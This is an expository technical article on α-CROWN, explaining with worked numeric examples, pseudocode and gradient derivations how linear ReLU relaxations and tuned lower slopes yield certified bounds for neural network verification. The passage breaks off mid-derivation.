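# Gradient-based optimization of ReLU relaxation slopes in α-CROWN

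## How linear bounds certify a ReLU network

α-CROWN is an algorithm for proving things about neural networks. Given a trained network and a set of allowed inputs, it computes a number that lies below the network's output for every input in the set. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced the method under the name "optimized LiRPA" (the letters stand for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). It works on networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z): it leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU network alternates layers of weighted sums with layers of ReLUs. Most of α-CROWN's machinery comes from an older method, CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, had published two years earlier.

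### The verification problem

Image classifiers motivated much of this work. A classifier that labels a photo correctly may mislabel it after a change to the pixels that a person would never notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing thousands of altered photos can find one, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

Verification tries to prove that no allowed change to a photo alters its label. Let x₀ be the original photo and ε the most that any pixel may change. The set C of allowed inputs is then a box containing every x whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x₀. The network gives each class a score and picks the highest, so let f(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival. This subtraction is linear, so it can be folded into the network's last layer. If f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C, then, ignoring ties, no allowed change can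 switch the label to that rival. Proving this for every rival certifies the photo.

C can be any ball ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p = ∞ gives the box and p = 2 gives a round ball. f does not have to come from a classifier. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put questions about the stability of neural controllers into this form in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) did the same for a network that reconstructs images from a noisy radio signal in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*. They certified that the average pixel error could not exceed 0.128, and the largest they then measured on real radios was 0.082.

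To prove that f is nonnegative on C, it is enough to find a nonnegative certified bound, which is a number that provably lies below f on all of C. A certified bound of 0.3 completes the proof whether the true minimum is 0.31 or 5, so there is no need to find the minimum itself. A negative certified bound is inconclusive, because the network may fail somewhere in C or the bound may just be loose.

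It makes sense to accept a lower bound instead of the exact minimum because deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-hard. A fast general method for this problem would also solve a huge family of other problems for which no fast method is known. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either on (passing its input along) or off (giving zero). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, the minimization of a linear function under linear constraints, which computers handle well. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built an exact solver around this fact. But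 n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and Reluplex, an early exact solver, could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons.

Approximations with guaranteed accuracy are also hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered the smallest perturbation that changes a label, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate its size to within a factor of roughly ln n, where n is the number of neurons. Any fast method must therefore be very loose on some networks, though the hope is that these aren't the ones people care about.

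Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. CROWN and α-CROWN by themselves are sound but incomplete, and return either "true" or "unknown". Their soundness applies to the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network runs in rounded arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built networks that pass verification and then misbehave under a particular machine's rounding or order of operations.

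### Two ways to relax a ReLU

Everything in the network except the ReLUs is linear. Suppose we have proved that the input z to one ReLU stays between l and u for every x in C. These are the neuron's pre-activation bounds, or intermediate bounds. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear on [l, u], and the neuron is stable. The neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u, because the ReLU then bends at zero, inside the interval.

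Now draw an unstable ReLU, with z on the horizontal axis and the output h on the vertical. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs at 45 degrees to (u, u). A straight line joining the two ends closes off a triangle, which three inequalities describe:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers replaced the exact ReLU with this triangle and let h take any value inside it. The relaxed network can produce every output the real one can, so its minimum is no higher than the real minimum, and any lower bound on the relaxed minimum is also a lower bound on the real one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU.

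Minimizing f with triangles in place of ReLUs is a linear program, and its value is the LP bound. Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that this program has no closed-form solution. It therefore needs a solver, which must run separately for every neuron whose range is wanted, and this is slow. In a comparison by Weng and colleagues, their own solver-free method was between 33 and 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programs, and the perturbation sizes it certified were usually within about 10% of the others.

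A looser relaxation with only one line on each side makes the solver unnecessary. The upper line is unchanged, with slope u/(u − l) and intercept −ul/(u − l). A single line through the origin replaces the triangle's two lower sides, giving the bound h ≥ αz. Its slope α, the lower slope, can be any number from 0 to 1, because for positive z the ReLU outputs z, which is at least αz, and for negative z it outputs 0, while αz is at most 0. The region between the two lines is larger than the triangle, so the relaxation is less precise, but substituting the lines for h turns a linear expression in h into a linear bound in z.

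### The backward pass

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the substitution works. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

f(x) = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.8.

The true minimum of f on this box is 0.8, attained at x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1, so the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds. We now check whether two linear bounds per neuron can prove it.

The value z₁ ranges from −1 to 3 and z₂ from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable. To bound f from below, every term needs a bound from below. ReLU(z₁) has the coefficient +1, so its lower line goes in. Take the slope 1 for now, which gives ReLU(z₁) ≥ z₁. ReLU(z₂) has the coefficient −1, and subtracting a number does the most damage when the number is large, so here the upper line goes in: ReLU(z₂) ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1. Together,

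f(x) ≥ z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1) + 1.8 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.8.

The right-hand side is now a linear function of the input, with no ReLUs. Setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit minimizes it over a box. Here the minimum is −0.2, at x₁ = x₂ = −1. Because this certified bound is negative, the verifier must return "unknown", even though the property holds by a comfortable margin.

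At x₁ = x₂ = −1, the network outputs 1.8. There, z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0, so both ReLUs output 0, but the lower line for z₁ gives −1 and the upper line for z₂ gives 1. Each line is off by one unit, and together these errors account for the whole drop from 1.8 to −0.2.

The last step has a formula for any ball, which follows from Hölder's inequality. The minimum of a·x + b over ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε is

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

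For a box, q = 1, so the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the example, the penalty is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the bound is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, as before. If the allowed set were instead the disc of radius 1 inside the box, q would be 2 and the penalty would be √2.5, or about 1.58. The same linear function would then certify the property, with a bound of about 0.22.

A deeper network requires repeating the substitution at each layer of ReLUs. Once the lines have replaced the last layer of ReLUs, the expression is linear in the values entering that layer. Those values are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so writing them out gives new coefficients on the previous layer's ReLUs. The sign of each coefficient determines which line replaces that ReLU, and the process continues back to the input. This is the backward pass, and the quantity it starts from is its target.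 For an upper bound on the target, the two lines swap roles. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting linear functions enclose the network's output on all of C. The computation resembles backpropagation, with the slopes of the lines in place of derivatives. Li and colleagues describe its running time as close to that of an ordinary gradient pass.

A simpler method, interval bound propagation, passes a range for each neuron forward through the layers. On the small network it also gives −0.2, by pairing the lowest value of ReLU(z₁), which is 0, with the highest value of ReLU(z₂), which is 2. No single input produces both, because z₂ is highest only at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where z₁ equals 1. Interval bounds ignore the fact that the two neurons share their inputs, whereas the backward pass adds up the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ across neurons and lets them partly cancel. In the example, the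 backward pass with slope 1 gains nothing from this. Ignoring shared inputs loosens the bounds more over many layers, and Le and colleagues note that interval bounds on deep networks often become too wide to be useful.

### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

The two lines depend on the pre-activation bounds l and u. In the first hidden layer, z is a linear function of the input, so the closed formula gives its exact range. For a neuron in a deeper layer, we treat its pre-activation as the target and run one backward pass for the lower bound and one for the upper bound. These passes require pre-activation bounds for all earlier layers, so the computation goes layer by layer, starting from the input.

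Suppose the f of the small network is the input to a ReLU in a second hidden layer. Its true range is 0.8 to 4.8, so that ReLU is always on. The backward pass with lower slopes of 1 returns a range of −0.2 to 5.3. Because this range crosses zero, the neuron counts as unstable, and the backward pass for every later target has to replace the ReLU with two lines even though its input is always positive.

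The upper line has height −ul/(u − l) at the origin, which is 1 for the bounds −2 and 2, but only 0.5 for −1 and 1. Wider pre-activation bounds therefore raise the upper line, which loosens the bounds on the next layer and, in turn, on every later layer up to the output.

Bounding the hidden neurons also takes most of the computing time. Zhang and colleagues count on the order of mn³ operations to bound the outputs of a network with m layers of n neurons when the pre-activation bounds are already known, and m²n³ when those bounds must be computed too. The full computation still took only about a minute on one processor core for a network of over 10,000 neurons.

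### Splitting the problem

When the answer is "unknown", one remedy is branch and bound, which divides C into sub-domains, computes a certified bound on each, and takes the smallest as the bound for C. It then splits any sub-domain whose bound is still negative. It stops when every sub-domain has a non-negative bound, when it finds an input that violates the property, or when time runs out.

One way to cut is to halve the input box along one coordinate. Another is to pick an unstable neuron and treat z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases, which makes that neuron stable in both. In the small network, we can split on z₂. If z₂ ≥ 0, then ReLU(z₂) = z₂, and the backward pass gives f(x) ≥ z₁ − z₂ + 1.8 = 2x₂ + 2.8. If z₂ < 0, then ReLU(z₂) = 0, and f(x) ≥ z₁ + 1.8 = x₁ + x₂ + 2.8. Both bounds are at least 0.8 over the input box, so this single split proves what was previously "unknown", and 0.8 is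 also the exact minimum of f.

But the choice of neuron matters. Splitting on z₁ leaves a bound of −0.2 in both cases, because the plain backward pass makes z₁ stable without using what the condition z₁ ≥ 0 or z₁ < 0 implies about the inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives this as the reason naive neuron splits may fail to tighten the bounds.

In practice, a verifier tries the methods that need the least computation first. The pipeline that Li and colleagues describe searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes one round of linear bounds on all of C, and starts branching only if both are inconclusive. Branching may produce tens of thousands of sub-domains, each needing its own certified bound, so getting tighter bounds with the same amount of computation helps many times over.

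### Fixed rules for the lower slope

The slope 1 in the lower line for ReLU(z₁) was an arbitrary choice in the example. Early methods set this slope by formula. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin algorithm made the lower line parallel to the upper one, with α = u/(u − l). Wong and Kolter (2017) used the same slope in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They worked with the dual of the triangle's linear program, a companion problem in which every permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound. Their formulas allowed any α between 0 and 1, and they fixed it at u/(u − l). With parallel lines, the coefficients don't depend on which of the two lines a neuron gets, so the upper and lower bounds on a target have the same coefficients on the input and differ only in their constants.

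CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 to the left of the origin and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The sum is linear in α, so its minimum is always at one of the two extremes. DeepPoly, developed by another group, is equivalent for ReLUs, and *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) treats the two as a single relaxation.

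CROWN's rule certified larger values of ε than Fast-Lin's on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest ε that each method could certify and averaged it over 100 images. CROWN's average was 19 to 21% larger on a four-layer network for handwritten digits, depending on the norm, and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for small colour photos. Its running time was roughly double Fast-Lin's. When every pixel could change by up to ε, the average certified ε on the photo network rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, which is still very small.

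On the small network the ranking flips. CROWN's rule prescribes the slope 1 for z₁, whose bounds are −1 and 3, and that is the choice that gave −0.2. The parallel rule prescribes 3/4. Substituting it gives

f(x) ≥ 0.75z₁ − (0.5z₂ + 1) + 1.8 = 0.25x₁ + 1.25x₂ + 1.55,

with a minimum of 0.05. The property now has its proof, without any splitting. If f feeds a further ReLU, that neuron also comes out stable, as it should.

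Yet CROWN's line has a smaller area between it and the ReLU, 0.5 compared with 1.5 for the parallel line. The area gives equal weight to every z from −1 to 3, but the certified bound depends on one corner of the box, x₁ = x₂ = −1. At that corner z₁ is −1, where the line of slope 1 is farthest below the ReLU. Both rules set the slope from l and u alone, so it doesn't depend on the target or where the target's minimum falls. Since every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, a verifier doesn't have to use either rule, and α-CROWN tunes the slopes to the target instead.

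## The lower slope as a free parameter

α-CROWN gives each unstable neuron its own number α between 0 and 1 and uses the line αz as the lower bound on that neuron's ReLU. These slopes are parameters of the proof and not of the network. Changing them leaves every weight and every output of the network as it was.

### Why every slope from 0 to 1 is valid

Subtracting αz from ReLU(z) confirms that the line is valid and shows how far off it is:

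if z ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) − αz = (1 − α)z ≥ 0, because α ≤ 1;

if z < 0, then ReLU(z) − αz = α|z| ≥ 0, because α ≥ 0.

Raising α brings the line closer to the ReLU for positive z and moves it away for negative z, so no single slope is tightest for every z.

The proof that the backward pass encloses the network's output holds for any valid lines, so every assignment of slopes to neurons yields a certified bound. Xu and colleagues describe the slopes as free variables that do not affect the correctness of the bounds. A proof can therefore use slopes found by an unreliable search. If the search stops early or settles on poor slopes, the bound is looser than it could have been but still holds, so nobody has to check that the slopes are optimal.

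The upper line has a single best slope. Zhang and colleagues allow any upper line of the form a(z − l) with a ≥ u/(u − l). Since z − l is never negative on the neuron's range, the smallest a gives the lowest line at every point, which is the line joining the two ends of the graph. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) calls a lower line "tightest" if no other valid line lies above it throughout the interval, and every line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 meets that definition. Such a line, αz, stays below the ReLU for every real z, so its slope remains valid when l and u change, but a verifier has to recompute the upper line because it is valid only between those bounds.

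If α is outside the range from 0 to 1, the method can certify false statements. Let x range from −2 to 2 and let f(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5x. With α = 1.5, replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives 1.5x − 1.5x = 0, so the verifier would certify that f is nonnegative, but f(2) = 2 − 3 = −1. A negative slope fails for negative x. With α = −0.5, the same substitution gives a supposed lower bound of 0 for ReLU(x) + 0.5x, but this function equals −1 at x = −2.

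A line that is too steep becomes a valid lower bound if we lower it far enough. On [−2, 2], for instance, 1.5z − 1 never exceeds the ReLU. Such a line may help in a deep network even though it never exceeds the line z on that interval. Lyu and colleagues observed that when one lower line lies above another across all of [l, u], the higher line can sometimes produce a worse final bound. The backward pass replaces z with bounds from earlier layers, and those can correspond to values of z outside [l, u], where the higher line may become the lower one. Lyu and colleagues also proved that the higher line cannot produce a worse bound if the verifier uses the same lines for every neuron it bounds. They searched only slopes from 0 to 1 to keep the implementation simple, and noted that a wider search should give even tighter bounds. α-CROWN uses the same range.

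### One neuron in three functions

The best slope depends on the rest of the network, as an example with one neuron shows. Suppose the input to a ReLU is x, which ranges from −2 to 2, so l = −2 and u = 2. The functions ReLU(x), ReLU(x) − x/2 and ReLU(x) − x all have a true minimum of 0, since the first is zero for all x ≤ 0 and positive elsewhere, the second is |x|/2, and the third is zero for all x ≥ 0 and positive elsewhere.

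Replacing the ReLU with αx turns them into αx, (α − 1/2)x and (α − 1)x. Each is a line through the origin, so its minimum over [−2, 2] is −2 times the absolute value of its slope.

| Function | Certified bound | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | −2α | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| ReLU(x) − x/2 | −2\|α − 1/2\| | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − x | −2(1 − α) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Fast-Lin's parallel rule picks the slope 1/2 here, which is exact for the second function and off by 1 for the other two. CROWN's rule picks 1, which is exact for the third function and off by 2 for the first. Always choosing 0 would be exact for the first function and off by 2 for the third. CROWN's choice is also arbitrary in this case, because the area between the lower line and the ReLU is 2α + 2(1 − α) = 2 for any slope α. Minimizing the area therefore leaves a tie, which the rule breaks in favour of 1.

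No formula that uses only l and u can give the best lower slope in every case. For any c between 0 and 1, the function ReLU(x) − cx has a true minimum of 0 and a certified lower bound of −2|α − c|, which is exact only when α = c. The neuron has the same l and u in all of these functions, so the formula would give the same slope for each, and the bound would be exact for at most one. The best slope depends on c, which appears only in the term −cx, outside the neuron.

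Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, also note that, for activation functions in general, lines that minimize the area at each neuron are only locally optimal and may not give the tightest bound on the output. A rule that looks worse at each neuron can even give exact results for the network. In a small classifier built by Zhu and colleagues, with two input coordinates and a V-shaped gap between its two classes, Fast-Lin finds the exact worst-case margin for every sample of one class, even though some of the neurons are unstable.

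A proof rarely needs the exact slope, though. To show that ReLU(x) − x/2 never falls below −0.1, any α from 0.45 to 0.55 works.

### When a slope matters

Some bounds don't contain a given neuron's α at all. Suppose that, during the backward pass for a lower bound, an unstable ReLU(z) has the coefficient a. Then

a·ReLU(z) ≥ a·αz if a ≥ 0,

a·ReLU(z) ≥ a·u(z − l)/(u − l) if a < 0.

Only the first line contains α. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) states as a lemma that a neuron contributes a free slope only if it is unstable and its coefficient is nonnegative. If the coefficient is zero, the slope is present but has no effect. For an upper bound on the target, α appears where the coefficient is negative instead.

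For −ReLU(x), again on [−2, 2], α affects only the upper bound. The lower bound uses the upper line, x/2 + 1, so it is −x/2 − 1. Its minimum is −2, at x = 2, which is also the true minimum of −ReLU(x). The upper bound uses the lower line, αx. Since −ReLU(x) ≤ −αx, the certified upper bound is 2α, reached at x = −2. The true maximum is 0, so the bound is exact when α = 0 and too high by 2 when α = 1.

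The lower slope α affects upper bounds on the output even though the ReLU's upper line is fixed. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) give this as the reason their C++ implementation of α-CROWN also tunes lower slopes when it computes upper bounds.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.8, contains both cases. Call the lower slopes α₁ and α₂. In the lower bound, ReLU(z₁) has a positive coefficient and ReLU(z₂) a negative one, so only α₁ appears:

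f(x) ≥ (α₁ − 0.5)x₁ + (α₁ + 0.5)x₂ + α₁ + 0.8.

Over the box, the minimum of the right-hand side is 0.3 − |α₁ − 0.5|, so any α₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 proves the property. The parallel rule succeeded because its slope of 3/4 falls just inside this interval, while CROWN's rule failed because its slope of 1 falls outside it. The best slope, 0.5, gives a bound of 0.3, which is still below the true minimum of 0.8.

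The upper bound depends only on α₂. The same calculation gives 4.8 when α₂ is at most 0.75 and 3.3 + 2α₂ when it is larger. The true maximum is 4.8, so the bound is exact over three quarters of the permitted range. CROWN's rule sets α₂ to 1, which gives a bound of 5.3.

In this network the coefficients are the weights of the last layer. In a deeper network, the relevant coefficient is the one a neuron has accumulated when the backward pass reaches it. This depends on the slopes in later layers, so changing one of those slopes can determine whether an earlier one affects the bound. Suppose a neuron's output h goes with weight 1 into two later unstable ReLUs, A and B, and the target is ReLU(A) − ReLU(B). For a lower bound, A gets its lower line, with slope α_A, and B gets its upper line, with a slope of, say, 1/2. The coefficient on h is then α_A − 1/2. If α_A is above 1/2, the earlier neuron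 gets its lower line, and its own slope affects the bound. If α_A is below 1/2, the neuron gets its upper line, and its own slope does not affect the bound.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) puts this dependence into a formula.

 Let φₖ(c) be the best lower bound these lines can give on a weighted sum of layer k's outputs, with weights c. Then

φₖ(c) = max over α of [ φₖ₋₁(Wᵀg(α)) + bᵀg(α) + h(α) ],

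where W and b are the layer's weights and biases, and g(α) and h(α) are the coefficients and the constant left after the lines have replaced the ReLUs. The slopes of layer k thus determine which weighted sum the backward pass has to bound in layer k − 1.

### From fixed rules to tuned slopes

Before α-CROWN, α was a free parameter in Wong and Kolter's formulas and in CROWN's, but both methods fixed the slope by a rule.

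Lyu and colleagues turned the choice into an optimization problem in 2019. They first proved that if CROWN uses the same lines for every neuron it bounds, its closed formula already gives the optimum of the linear program built from those lines, so any improvement had to come from different lines. Their method, FROWN, lets each neuron have its own set of lines in the layers before it and adjusts them by projected gradient descent to raise the neuron's lower bound or reduce its upper bound. They also showed that this problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers, so the descent may miss the best lines.

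They measured the gain by the largest ε each method could certify. On ReLU networks for diagnosing faults in electric drives, with 20 neurons per layer, FROWN's ε was 11% larger than CROWN's with four layers and 25% larger with twelve. Linear programs with the full triangle relaxation improved on CROWN by 12% and 37%, but took two to three times as long as FROWN. On a seven-layer digit classifier with 100 neurons per layer, the linear programs had not finished one image after 10,000 seconds, while FROWN took less than a minute.

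The results on wide networks were less consistent. For photo classifiers with 2,048 ReLUs per layer, Lyu and colleagues tuned the neurons' slopes in groups to save time. The change in ε ranged from a 17% gain to a 0.6% loss, so tuned slopes did not always beat CROWN's rule.

Xu and colleagues released their method in 2020 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2021. They aimed the search at the network's output. If L(x, α) is the linear function that the backward pass produces, the certified bound they were after is

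max over α of ( min over x in C of L(x, α) ).

Hölder's inequality gives the inner minimum in closed form, so only the slopes have to be optimized. Software for training neural networks can compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope and runs on graphics processors. This made the search fast enough to repeat on the many sub-domains of branch and bound.

The method got its name later. Wang and colleagues remarked in 2021 that people sometimes called it α-CROWN, after the symbol for the slope. Their own β-CROWN added a second set of tunable numbers, β, to account for the conditions that branch and bound imposes when it splits a neuron. Le and colleagues describe DeepPoly, CROWN's equivalent for ReLUs, as a special case of α-CROWN with zero optimization steps and every slope set to 0 or 1.

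For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, either the upper or the lower line can be tunable, because a tangent can touch the curve at many different points. Where the curve is concave, any tangent is a valid upper line and the chord between the two ends is the lower line; where it is convex, the roles are reversed. If the neuron's range includes both parts, both lines may be adjustable. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose between the lines by the same sign rule as for ReLUs, but a negative coefficient can also select a tunable line. The permitted slopes also depend on l and u, so Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, compute a separate range for each neuron and derive the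 line's height from its slope. Kern and colleagues handle almost any activation function by choosing a slope first and then shifting the line up or down until it is valid. For a ReLU and a slope between 0 and 1, the highest valid lower line always passes through the origin, so α is the only number to tune. The extra freedom with smooth functions may be one reason why FROWN gained more on sigmoid networks, where its certified ε was up to 93% larger than CROWN's.

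## Projected gradient ascent on the certified bound

α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the highest certified bound. In the linear function L(x, α) = a·x + b that the backward pass produces, both a and b depend on the slopes, so the quantity to maximize over α is

g(α) = min over x in C of L(x, α),

with every slope between 0 and 1. For an upper bound on the target, it minimizes over α the maximum over x of the linear upper function.

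Xu and colleagues' printed formula minimizes over α where it should maximize, so taken literally it would select the slopes that give the loosest bound. For ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−2, 2], it would give a lower bound of −1, although the slope 1/2 gives 0. This looks like a slip, since they describe tightening the bound, and Wang and colleagues write a maximum, as do LeCates and Wu.

Trying every combination of slopes is impractical for all but the smallest networks. With eleven candidate values per slope, 20 unstable neurons have more than 10²⁰ combinations. A gradient shows how the bound responds to a small change in each slope, and software can compute it for all slopes at once with about as much computation as the backward pass itself.

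### The loop

For a ball of radius ε around x₀, the procedure is:

```
α ← the slopes that CROWN's rule prescribes
best ← −∞
repeat up to T times:
    a, b ← backward pass with slopes α
    g ← a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q          (minimum over x)
    best ← the larger of best and g
    if best ≥ 0: stop              (the property is proved)
    α ← α + η · (gradient of g with respect to α)
    α ← α with every entry clamped to [0, 1]
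    η ← η · decay
return best
```

η is the step size, or learning rate. Clamping replaces a slope below 0 with 0 and a slope above 1 with 1. This is the "projection" in projected gradient ascent, and the bound's validity depends on it, because the method can certify false statements if a slope is outside that range. Many papers describe the method as gradient descent instead, because standard software minimizes a loss. The loss is the negative of the bound or, for several outputs, the negative of the sum of their bounds.

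LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, first runs an ordinary CROWN pass, records the slope at each unstable neuron and starts the ascent from those slopes. The first bound is then CROWN's own, so if the verifier keeps the best bound found, the result cannot be worse than CROWN's. Le and colleagues give simpler pseudocode that returns the bound from the last pass, even if an earlier one was better. The slope update after that pass has no effect on the result.

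Xu and colleagues take 100 steps to bound the output on all of C. LeCates and Wu used 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.5. Kern and colleagues also used 20 steps, at a rate of 0.05, to tune their lines for general activation functions. Le and colleagues note that T steps require T full backward passes. Xu and colleagues say the whole procedure is still one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, because it runs entirely on a graphics processor.

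The loop above keeps the pre-activation bounds l and u fixed to make the basic mechanism easier to see. In practice, a verifier often recomputes them in every round and propagates the gradient through them as well.

### The gradient for one hidden layer

Take a network with a single hidden layer,

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ·ReLU(zⱼ(x)) + c,

where each zⱼ is a linear function of the input. In the lower bound L(x, α), an unstable neuron with wⱼ ≥ 0 contributes wⱼαⱼzⱼ(x), and no other neuron contributes a slope. For a fixed x, the derivative of L with respect to αⱼ is therefore wⱼzⱼ(x) if the weight is positive and zero otherwise.

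The certified bound is L at the minimizing input x*, and x* itself depends on the slopes. To first order this makes no difference. On a box, x* is a corner, and the signs of the coefficients in a determine which one. A small enough change in α leaves these signs alone, so x* stays where it is. On a round ball, x* = x₀ − εa/‖a‖₂ does move, but it moves along the surface of the ball from a point where L is already at its minimum, and so the first-order change is zero. The gradient is

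∂g/∂αⱼ = max(wⱼ, 0) · zⱼ(x*).

Gradient ascent raises a neuron's slope if its pre-activation at x* is positive and lowers the slope if the pre-activation is negative.

For the network f(x) = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.8 from the earlier sections, CROWN's slope α₁ = 1 gave a bound of −0.2, with the minimum at x₁ = x₂ = −1. At that point z₁ = −1 and its weight is 1, so the formula gives a gradient of −1. With η = 0.1 and no decay, two steps lower the slope from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.8. The bound rises from −0.2 to −0.1 and then 0, which proves the property that CROWN could not prove.

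### Deeper networks

With more layers, the weight wⱼ gives way to the coefficient that has accumulated on the neuron by the time the backward pass reaches it. Once the backward pass has chosen a line for every ReLU, L is simply the original network with each ReLU replaced by its line. Away from ties, the chain rule then gives

∂g/∂αⱼ = max(Aⱼ, 0) · ẑⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the accumulated coefficient and ẑⱼ is the value that reaches neuron j when x* passes through this network of lines. In the first hidden layer ẑⱼ is the true pre-activation. In later layers it can differ from the true one, and even have the opposite sign, because the earlier lines are only approximations.

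Automatic differentiation makes it unnecessary to program this formula by hand. The backward pass consists of matrix products, additions and choices based on the sign of a coefficient. Software for training neural networks records these operations as it carries them out, then applies the chain rule to them in reverse order. Training uses the same technique to compute gradients with respect to the weights, but in α-CROWN the weights stay fixed and the slopes are adjusted instead. LeCates and Wu built Luna on the Torch library for this reason, so the C++ program needs no differentiation code of its own. Xu and colleagues contrast their approach with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly written directly for graphics processors, where the gradients would have to be derived and programmed by hand.

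### Kinks and step sizes

The certified bound is not a smooth function of the slopes. For ReLU(x) − x/2 on [−2, 2], it is −2|α − 1/2|, which has a sharp peak at α = 1/2. If α is above 1/2, the minimizing input is −2 and the gradient is −2. If α is below 1/2, the minimizing input is 2 and the gradient is 2. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1, plain steps with η = 0.1 give:

| Steps taken | Slope α | Minimizing input x* | Gradient | Certified bound |
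|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −2 | −2 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −2 | −2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −2 | −2 | −0.2 |

From here the slope alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever, and the bound stays at −0.2. The peak is a kink, where the gradient changes sign without shrinking first, so a fixed η makes the ascent jump back and forth across it. Near a smooth maximum, the gradient would shrink and shorten the steps.

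Such kinks are common because g has one wherever the minimizing input switches from one corner of the box to another. The best slopes often lie exactly at a kink. In the two-neuron network, the best value of α₁ is 0.5, where the coefficient of x₁ is zero and every input with x₂ = −1 is a minimizer. At a kink, g has a range of possible gradients instead of a single gradient, so Wang and colleagues write "(super)gradient" for the direction that the software returns.

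In the one-neuron example, shrinking the step size helps the slope land closer to 1/2, though it still crosses that value repeatedly. If η starts at 0.1 and falls by 10% after every step, the slope is about 0.494 after nine steps and the bound is about −0.012. The tenth step raises the slope to 0.571, where the bound is −0.143. A verifier that stopped here and returned the last bound instead of the best one would lose most of the progress.

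Too much decay can also keep the bound loose. If η halves after every step, the slope moves by 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, and so on. These moves add up to less than 0.4, so the slope never gets below 0.6 and the bound never gets above −0.2. The learning rate and its decay affect how tight the bound is after a given number of steps, and the best values may differ from one network to another.

### Poor local optima

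With one hidden layer, kinks are the only difficulty. For each fixed x, L(x, α) is linear in the slopes, so g is the minimum of a family of linear functions. Such a minimum is concave, which means that the bound at the midpoint of two slope settings is at least the average of the bounds at those settings. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so if the ascent reaches a point where it can no longer improve the bound, it has found the best one.

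In deeper networks this breaks down, because the backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − x/2 + 1/2), with x from −2 to 2.

The value entering the outer ReLU is |x|/2 + 1/2, so it is never below 1/2, and the true minimum of f is 1/2. Suppose, however, that the verifier has bounded this value using CROWN's slope of 1 for the inner ReLU. The resulting range is −0.5 to 1.5, which makes the outer neuron unstable. With α₁ for the inner slope and α₂ for the outer one, the backward pass gives

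L(x, α) = α₂(α₁x − x/2 + 1/2), so g(α) = α₂(1/2 − 2|α₁ − 1/2|).

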